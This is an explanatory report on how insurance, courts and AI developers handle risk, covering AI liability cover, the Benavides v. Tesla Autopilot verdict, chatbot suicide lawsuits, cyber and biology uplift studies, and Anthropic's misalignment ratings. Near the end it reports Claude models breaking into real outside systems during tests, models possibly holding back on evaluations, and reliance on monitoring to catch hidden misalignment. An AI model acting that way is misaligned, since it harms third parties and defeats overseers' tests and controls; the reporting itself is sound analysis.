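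AI developers have the largest reported insurance gap. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as much, and Anthropic was to pay it from its own funds. This comparison is only a rough indication of the gap because the two companies' policies and lawsuits differ. CSIS puts the gap at about a factor of ten.

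Developers pass much of the remaining risk to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000, however much harm a wrong answer did. The big providers protect their customers against intellectual property claims, but generally not against claims for injury, discrimination or defamation. If a customer's own insurer also excludes AI, the customer has to pay those claims itself.

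### Does exclusion work as a ban?

CSIS calls insurance the "de facto" most important regulator of AI deployment in the United States, and argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they can't insure. As an example, it cites the 2012 American and European sanctions that cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload, and Iran's exports collapsed.

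That worked because the ports required insurance. Many American states also require it for driverless cars, so an insurer's refusal could keep a fleet off the road. No comparable rule stops a shop from using an uninsured chatbot. CSIS points out that business customers routinely ask suppliers for proof of insurance, which could have a similar effect. But a supplier whose liability policy excludes AI can still provide that proof, and the customer would have to read the exclusions to notice the gap.

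The evidence that a lack of insurance slows AI deployment is weak. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI projects, but they cited fear of errors and malfunctions. Over 90% of corporate insurance buyers told the Geneva Association that they needed cover for AI, and more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though their survey answers did not commit them to buying it.

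Business spending on frontier AI more than tripled in 2025. Most of the risk that year fell under silent coverage, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI, and insurers had not priced it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models worldwide with far less insurance than they might need. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insurability to prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is forming, as one did for cyberattacks.

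CSIS accepts that today's standard policies generally cover AI, so its warning is a forecast about what happens when companies renew them. Spending in 2025 can't refute it, because ISO's clauses weren't yet available. The first firms to lose cover will provide better evidence, particularly small ones that can't absorb a large claim. For now, calling the exclusions a ban greatly overstates their observed effects.

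### When insurance makes people safer

Insurance can improve or reduce safety. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs moral hazard against insurers' efforts to prevent losses. Insurers can charge less for safer systems, make customers pay part of each loss, carry out inspections, fund safety research, or refuse to pay customers who break the policy's terms. Insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

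Insurance could reduce AI risk most when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might do. Suppose a firm worth $2 million runs an AI system with a 1% chance per year of doing $100 million of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $20,000. A safeguard that costs $100,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $10,000, so a firm that considers only its own money won't buy it. An insurer responsible for the full $100 million would save $500,000 a year in expected claims and could offer a large discount to any customer who installed the safeguard.

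Excluding AI risk from a policy removes the moral hazard that insurance creates, but it also removes the insurer's supervision. A company rich enough to pay for its own mistakes may become more careful when it loses cover. A company that can't pay has no such incentive, and its victims receive less compensation.

Trout expects insurance to do the most good for catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. Customers already stop buying from a company whose product fails them, but people living near a chemical plant can't put that pressure on its owner. Insurers also have to be able and willing to check what they insure. American motor insurers, for example, founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, and insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

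Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. CSIS summarises work by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow security demands, and probably helped finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing ransoms. AIUC is trying to avoid this by requiring customers to pass an audit against its own standard, with outside tests every quarter. It is too early to know whether its customers have fewer accidents. A shared database of AI incidents, which both CSIS and its critics Schwarcz and Wolff want, would help answer that, but only if it also recorded how much people use each system. Incident counts without usage, like robotaxi crash reports without mileage, don't show how often accidents happen for a given amount of use.

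### Compulsory cover and a government backstop

The firm in the example would never choose to pay more than $1 million a year to protect assets of $2 million, which is the basic case for making insurance compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear operators.

Trout wants a narrow insurance requirement that would apply only to a few major developers and only to catastrophes, which ordinary policies tend to exclude. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, would cover them all. Developers couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. Captives, which OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered, keep the loss inside the company and bring in no outside inspector. A single insurer couldn't lose customers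 to a laxer competitor, and members of a mutual would have a reason to watch one another because they would share the cost of accidents. The weakness of a mutual is that the supervised companies would own their supervisor. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance but didn't fund the article.

Even a mutual might not be able to pay for the worst cases. In the United States, private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power at any price that utilities could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to a layered system in which each operator has private cover, all operators contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, and the government backs both. A 2026 report by Trout and colleagues from insurers, universities and AI companies outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. They prefer this to the federal terrorism insurance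 programme of 2002, which they consider in practice a subsidy that encourages moral hazard.

CSIS recommends preparing such a backstop but waiting for better data before starting it. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the paper, developed another of its proposals, licensed organisations that would verify AI systems. CSIS also acknowledges limits to the comparison with nuclear power. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, at known locations and under one regulator. A fault in an AI model could cause thousands of separate losses at companies in different industries, and someone would have to decide whether they counted as one accident.

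The law would need to define such an accident beforehand by specifying what kind of failure counts, how large the total loss must be and which official certifies it. Unclear wording can lead to long disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack because they disagreed about whether it counted as an act of war. They settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack and the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

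## How courts weigh risk estimates

Judges and juries consider risk estimates in two kinds of case. When a company challenges a regulator, the judges ask whether the agency justified its use of an estimate. When an injured person sues a company, the court asks whether the design of a particular product caused that person's injury. The same estimate can be central to a case against a regulator and almost irrelevant to an injury case.

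### Reviewing a regulator's figures

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but there was little evidence about exposures as low as 10 parts per million. OSHA relied on a carcinogen policy that required industry to prove that a safe level existed. At the Supreme Court hearing, Justice John Paul Stevens remarked, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result", which the law review note *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* quotes in its opening.

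In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice Stevens wrote that Congress had wanted to eliminate significant harm, not to require absolute safety. In a part of the opinion that two other justices joined, he wrote that OSHA had to prove that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), the Court found the evidence of harm at that level "sketchy at best", though good enough to keep the old limit.

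Stevens gave two examples to show what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapour containing benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He left the agency to judge the risks in between and said the requirement to find a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

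The risks in the two examples are closer than they look, because one in a billion is the risk from a single drink of water and one in a thousand is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who has five drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks, for a lifetime risk of about 1 in 8,000. That is only eight times lower than one in a thousand. OSHA has since treated a risk of one in a thousand over a 45-year working life as significant. In 1987 it readopted the limit of 1 part per million, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk.

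The second case went against an agency that had removed a safety rule. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, but withdrew the requirement in 1981 before it took effect. Manufacturers planned to fit almost all cars with automatic belts that owners could detach, so the agency no longer expected the rule to save many lives. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the withdrawal was arbitrary because NHTSA had not adequately explained it. The Court found that doubts about the belts did not justify dropping airbags too, and that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

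The Court applied the same standard to repealing a safety rule as to making one. It ordered the agency to reconsider, or to keep or amend the rule in line with the agency's own analysis, but didn't order it to require airbags. According to a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice, the transport secretary then adopted a new requirement for passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

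In both cases, the judges asked who had to justify the level of risk and whether that agency had done so, rather than choosing a level themselves. The burden of proof depends on the statute. OSHA had to prove that benzene was dangerous before restricting it, whereas Waymo has to satisfy California that its cars are safe before it can carry passengers. A court reviewing an order like the November freeway ban would apply state law, but it would probably also want to see the reasoning behind "imminent hazard", which the Department of Motor Vehicles has published only in outline.

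### The Hand formula

Most injury cases don't involve an agency's reasoning. The oldest question in them is whether the defendant was careless, and the best-known attempt to express that as a calculation comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and sank with a cargo of flour while the man who was supposed to look after it was ashore. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident without it (P) times the loss (L). Someone who leaves out the precaution is negligent if

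B < P × L

Suppose a builder can put a fence around a trench for $300. Without the fence, there is a 1 in 500 chance that a passer-by will fall in and suffer $200,000 of harm, which is an expected loss of $400. With the fence, the chance is 1 in 5,000 and the expected loss is $40. The fence prevents $360 of expected harm for $300, so the builder should put it up. A warning light that halved the remaining risk for another $150 would prevent only $20 of expected harm, so the builder wouldn't be negligent for leaving it out.

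Judge Learned Hand's negligence rule is as close as injury law comes to an engineer's risk calculation. It compares the burden of a precaution with the expected damage from going without it, P × L, where P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Economists like the rule because, under certain conditions, it gives people a reason to take the efficient amount of care. Jurors seldom do the arithmetic. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and Hand later conceded that the quantities were very hard to measure.

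The formula tests whether a further precaution was worth its cost, so a good overall record doesn't settle whether a company was negligent. A robotaxi company could have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still be negligent if it had left out a cheap fix for a known fault. A company with a much worse record might not be negligent if it had taken every precaution worth its cost.

### Two tests for a defective design

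Someone injured by a product can also claim that its design was defective, which doesn't require proof that the maker was careless. Florida law has two tests for a defective design. A plaintiff may rely on either or both, and neither requires the safest possible design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it.

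The plaintiff must also show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury. A fleet's average is not much use to either side on this question.

Suppose cars with a driver-assistance system have 300 injury crashes in a year, and the same drivers would have had 1,000 without it. The system made no difference in 280 of the 300 crashes, but it caused the other 20 by making drivers so confident that they looked away from the road. Overall, it cut injury crashes by 70%. The design may still well fail the risk-utility test if the maker could have prevented those 20 crashes with a cheap camera that checks where the driver is looking, and kept all the other benefits, because the test compares the system with a better version of it rather than with having no system.

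The average doesn't prove the injured person's case either. The chance that the system caused a crash picked at random from the 300 is only 7%, far below "more likely than not". To win, she needs evidence about her own crash, such as the data the car recorded.

### The crash behind Benavides v. Tesla

A case against Tesla raised nearly all of these problems. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

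On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He had turned on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and didn't engage its emergency brakes. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

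Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He had told the emergency operator that he wasn't looking, and he accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs. The owner's manual warned that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been reaching for his phone even without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it.

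The plaintiffs answered that Tesla let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads its own manual ruled out. General Motors already restricted its comparable system, Super Cruise, to the roads it was designed for. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers build in such limits. McGee's car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he owned it. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot.

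Bloom let the design and warning claims go to a jury. She reasoned that an injury can have more than one legal cause and that McGee's fault didn't rule out Tesla's. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The victims were bystanders who had never accepted Autopilot's terms or seen its warnings. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case with bystander victims.

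Tesla's expert tested three other 2019 cars, a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo, to show that no manufacturer's system would have prevented the crash. Bloom admitted the tests run at night and at about 60 mph towards the side of a parked vehicle, because they were substantially similar to the crash. She excluded the tests in which a car approached the back of a target in its own lane, in daylight and at 25 mph.

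The plaintiffs faced the same rule when they wanted to use other Autopilot crashes as evidence. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, an order issued four days later by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Bloom postponed her ruling until the plaintiffs had listed, for each crash, the model, the type of collision, whether Autopilot was on and how its version differed from McGee's. A fleet's crash rate is almost the opposite kind of evidence, because it is useful for averaging over every road, hour and software version.

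### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla published a Vehicle Safety Report on its website that purported to show its cars were far safer with Autopilot than without it. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that cars with Autopilot were safer than human drivers and that the system could have saved about half a million people if everyone had had it.

In her pre-trial ruling, Bloom used these claims against Tesla. The company argued that it had no duty to warn drivers to pay attention because the danger was obvious. She replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which an ordinary buyer might not find obvious after so many claims about its abilities. McGee had apparently never heard Musk's statements, but that didn't matter because the test is about a reasonable person. Similarly, under the consumer-expectation test, a buyer can reasonably expect more safety from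 a product when the company says it is safer.

The plaintiffs also argued that the report misrepresented Autopilot's true crash rate. Bloom didn't decide whether the figures were wrong, but they could mislead because Tesla meant drivers to use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose highways have half the crash rate of other roads, and that 90% of Autopilot miles but only 40% of other miles are on highways. Cars using Autopilot would then have 31% fewer crashes per mile even if the system made no difference (1.1 against 1.6, with the highway rate as 1).

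Waymo's comparison matches roads much more carefully, and its cars have no driver to become complacent. But Waymo also shows its customers a percentage, and a lawyer for an injured passenger could ask a jury what an ordinary person would expect after reading it.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025 the jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. People in the experiments gave automation extra blame, but these jurors still held the driver mainly responsible. The 33% is Tesla's share of fault, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash or a measure of how much Autopilot changes the risk of crashing.

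Tesla has to pay about $243 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million is for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million is for Angulo, and the remaining $200 million is punitive damages. The first two sums are only Tesla's share of the compensation, which implies that the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. McGee had already settled. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, and that many similar cases had been dismissed or settled before trial.

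More than 80% of the money is therefore punitive damages, which require a much higher standard of proof. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In cases against car makers, the state's courts ask whether the company showed a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025 a Florida appeals court had refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, because it considered the system state of the art and compliant with industry standards. Bloom distinguished that case because the record before her included evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have restricted Autopilot, as another manufacturer had done with its own system.

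In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and its supporters filed briefs on 9 July. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. NetChoice, a technology trade group, joined business and insurance associations in arguing that the award holds a 2019 car to today's standards.

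That last objection is fairly strong for emergency braking, because Tesla's expert tested three other 2019 cars and offered the results as proof that none could have avoided the crash. It is much weaker for the restriction on roads, because General Motors already had one.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the compensation means only Tesla's own share, the limit would cut the punitive damages by $72 million, to about $128 million. The limit would have no effect if the compensation means the whole $129 million, because three times that is $387 million, well above the punitive damages awarded. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber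 of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

### When a company does the calculation

Punitive damages depend heavily on what a company knew, so a company that estimates a risk also creates evidence against itself. The standard example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned as a 13-year-old passenger. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million.

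The case is famous for a Ford memo that compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the harm they caused. The memo counted 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700, for a total of $49.5 million. Fixing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would have cost $137.5 million. On these figures, Ford would not have been negligent under the Hand formula for not making the fix.

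The Ford memo's reputation is partly wrong. Ford wrote it for federal regulators, about fuel leaks in rollovers, and used the regulators' value for a life. The Grimshaw jury never saw it, but did see evidence that Ford could have made the Pinto's tank safer for a few dollars per car. The memo's conclusion depends almost entirely on the value of a life, because the benefit of the fix would have exceeded its cost at any value above about $690,000.

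The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react to such calculations in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave almost 500 jury-eligible adults different versions of a case in which a car maker had decided against a safety improvement. They were more inclined to punish the company, and awarded more, when it had weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives at stake. Putting a higher value on each life did not help the company and tended to increase the award, probably because it gave participants a higher number to start from.

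If real jurors behave this way, they punish companies for comparing costs with expected harm, which is the comparison the Hand formula calls for. A cautious lawyer might then advise engineers not to write anything down. That would hurt everyone who relies on risk estimates, including regulators who ask for a safety case.

But the jurors may be punishing a company for knowing about a danger and not telling the people who bought the car, rather than for doing the calculation. They may also think it set too low a value on a life. The result for companies that used higher values counts against the second explanation but not the first. Running the experiment again with a company that publishes its analysis and warns its customers would help test the first. Jurors may also dislike the fact that the company keeps the savings while strangers bear the risk, which would be true whatever value it placed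 on a life.

Viscusi's experiment, like those on blame for automation, is weak evidence about the size of actual damages awards. Skipping the risk calculation doesn't protect a company. After the 737 MAX crashes, one of the main criticisms of Boeing was that it had decided not to analyse the failure of a single sensor. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs didn't need an internal memo because the safety board had put its warning in writing.

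### Chatbots and the missing rate of harm

Families have also sued chatbot makers, mostly over suicides. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a companion chatbot for the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI in California, and more families have sued since.

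These cases have no equivalent of crashes per million miles. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure doesn't measure harm, because some of those people would have been in the same danger without a chatbot, and a chatbot may have persuaded others to get help. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how many of them would have died without a chatbot, and no accepted figure exists.

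Insurers have trouble pricing these claims without a rate of harm, but the rate matters less to a jury because it decides about one person. In a chatbot case, the jury can read much of what happened in the saved conversations. These may be better evidence of the cause than a car's log is in a crash case, although they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

Even the Hand formula can work without a precise probability if the precaution is cheap. Suppose a safeguard that ends dangerous conversations and offers a crisis line costs a company $1 million a year, and a jury values a life at $10 million. Under the formula, the company should install it if it would prevent more than one death every ten years. With over a million people a week in such conversations, the plaintiffs could persuade a jury of that even if they and the company disagreed widely about how many deaths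 it would prevent.

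## How frontier AI developers and lawmakers set risk thresholds

Frontier models generally lack a measured rate of harm, as the chatbot lawsuits showed. Waymo can divide crashes by miles, but a frontier model does everything from homework to network administration, and no unit of use is comparable to a mile. The accidents that worry developers most, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, haven't happened, but that is weak evidence that they are unlikely. By the same arithmetic as for fatal crashes, a rate as high as 0.75 catastrophes a year would still be plausible after four years without one, and the models have changed many times in those four years.

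Smaller accidents happen, but counting them doesn't produce a rate either. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, but missed a fourth. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

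Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,600 times lower. The first rate covers only tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, while the second includes a huge number of transcripts in which no such accident was possible. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, with the usual safeguards switched off, so neither rate predicts what will happen when customers use the next model.

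### From a test score to a release

Developers lack a known rate of harm from their models, so they rely on tests of what a model can do. Before a release, the company gives the model tasks such as finding a flaw in software or answering questions about virology. Staff use the results to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers required safeguards. For a dangerous skill in biology, the safeguards might be filters that block certain requests and tighter security against theft of the model. The company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough and, if so, releases the model.

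A rule that a swimming pool must have a lifeguard if the water is deeper than 1.5 metres uses a threshold of this kind. Depth is easy to measure and is related to the risk of drowning, but the rule doesn't set an acceptable number of drownings or show how many the lifeguard prevents. A risk threshold would set the acceptable number, such as the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for aircraft.

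*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares how companies had defined their cyberattack thresholds by 2025. A model met OpenAI's "High" threshold if it removed existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Microsoft's threshold was "meaningful uplift" for an attacker of low to medium skill, where uplift is how much a model improves someone's chance of completing a harmful task. Magic, a small developer of coding models, set its threshold at a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta started from outcomes, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, and called the result a risk threshold. None of these definitions states how many such attacks,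 or how much damage a year, would be unacceptable.

Capability thresholds are practical because a company can test for them before release, without guessing how many criminals there are or what they want. Leonie Koessler and two colleagues argued in 2024 that risk thresholds are more principled but that risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

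### Putting a number on cyberattacks

To see what a risk threshold would involve, take an invented example. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 0.5 attacks of a certain type per year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage:

expected annual loss = 100 × 0.5 × 0.02 × $10 million = $10 million

If an AI model raises the success rate to 5%, the expected loss is $25 million. Someone with a $20 million limit would accept the risk at the original rate but not at 5%.

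Nobody knows the success rate that precisely. If experts can only place it between 1% and 10%, the expected loss is anywhere from $5 million to $50 million, and the limit is inside that range. The other factors are uncertain too. With 50 to 200 groups, 0.25 to 1 attempts each and a loss of $3 million to $30 million per success, the expected loss ranges from about $0.4 million to $600 million.

Small improvements at each step of an attack can also multiply. An attack that needs five steps, each with a 46% chance of working, succeeds about 2% of the time. If a model raises the chance for each step to 55%, the whole attack succeeds about 5% of the time. A capability test of a single step would show only a modest gain, even though the attack's overall chance of success had more than doubled.

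Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out how to do this calculation properly. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage AI risks. Their method has six steps:

1. choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method
2. break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage
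3. estimate each factor without AI, from past cases
4. pick tests whose results say something about the factors
5. ask experts how each factor would change if a model could solve a given test task
6. combine the answers by simulation, drawing values at random from each expert's range thousands of times

The last step in the invented example is to simulate the range of possible losses and how likely each part of that range is, since the four factors are unlikely to all be at their worst values together. A company or a regulator could then use statements such as "90% confident that the annual damage will stay below $1 billion".

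SaferAI applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave up to 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, then gave them again after a discussion. Repeating this for every scenario would have been too slow, so for the other eight the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts.

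On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts estimated that giving attackers the best AI of late 2025 would reduce the damage. They explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and pulled the average down, so part of the estimated reduction comes from the method.

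Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They value the numbers because experts who disagree about a figure can find out which factor they disagree on, which they can't do when they disagree about whether a risk is "severe". In their paper on the method, they also list its weaknesses. It favours kinds of attack that have happened before and probably understates very large losses. It treats some factors as unrelated when they aren't, since more criminals would presumably try an attack that had become easier. It also assumes that test results show what models can do. If models did worse in tests than they could, because testers failed to draw out their full abilities or because the models held back, every estimate would be too low.

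Other researchers would give up some precision. Wisakanto and colleagues proposed broad bands for likelihood, each covering a factor of ten or more. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated how much cheaper AI makes the hardest steps of an attack, but did not estimate the probability of success. Jackson's team favours networks of linked probabilities, much like SaferAI's, that evaluators could update as evidence arrives. Broad bands are probably the most honest way to report estimates that differ tenfold, but they would not settle a decision when the risk limit falls inside a band.

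### A trial with 153 novices

An experiment can directly measure one of these factors, the chance that someone with a model's help succeeds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial so far. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

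Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might seriously hinder novices or more than double their chances of success.

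Partial progress is a more sensitive measure. People with AI got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells, compared with 55% of those without it. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

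The same trial therefore supports both "no significant difference" and "40% more likely to succeed", and which summary matters depends on the question. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier estimated how much the danger of a lone attacker starting an epidemic would grow if AI let an extra 10% of science undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza. Most of the trial's participants were undergraduates in science or engineering. On a rough calculation, AI changed the participants' completion rate by between minus 9 and plus 6 percentage points. An increase of ten points therefore looks unlikely for the models, students and eight-week period tested, which is a firmer conclusion than the ratio allows.

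In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August. The trial's participants used both models. If the companies had waited for proof of uplift, this trial wouldn't have supplied it. They instead required evidence of safety, much as California does with Waymo, and a trial too small to exclude a doubling doesn't provide that evidence. Anthropic was still treating its models as past the biological weapons threshold in September 2026, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

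The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, also helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A real attack would be harder than the trial because attackers would have to find materials and equip a laboratory. But 40% of the participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and a determined attacker would probably learn to use it better. The models have also improved a great deal since. SaferAI chose automated tests over human trials because a trial is expensive and its result applies to models that developers soon replace. But automated tests had made the models look more useful to novices than they proved to be in the trial.

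### Anthropic's judgment that misalignment risk was low

Nobody can run a trial like this for misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic instead publishes a long argument that concludes with a verbal rating of the risk. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's rating was still "very low" in February 2026. The company raised it to "low" in August and attributed the change to the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The article described the category as one of "smaller hazards", although the category covers routes to catastrophe.

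In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supports the August verdict by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to do harm unnoticed, and that the misalignment it knows about would probably do little damage. It considers severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has escaped detection "very unlikely", partly because earlier models didn't turn out to have it. If a model did have it, Anthropic thinks monitoring and other barriers would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

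Readers can assign very different probabilities to those words. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 5% chance that a model has hidden misalignment, and "somewhat likely" to mean a 60% chance that the barriers hold. The chance of hidden misalignment and failed barriers is then 5% × 40%, or 2%. A reader who takes the words to mean 1% and 75% gets 0.25%. Both might call the result "low", but neither could tell how much the risk rose between "very low" and "low", and an insurer couldn't set a premium with either word.

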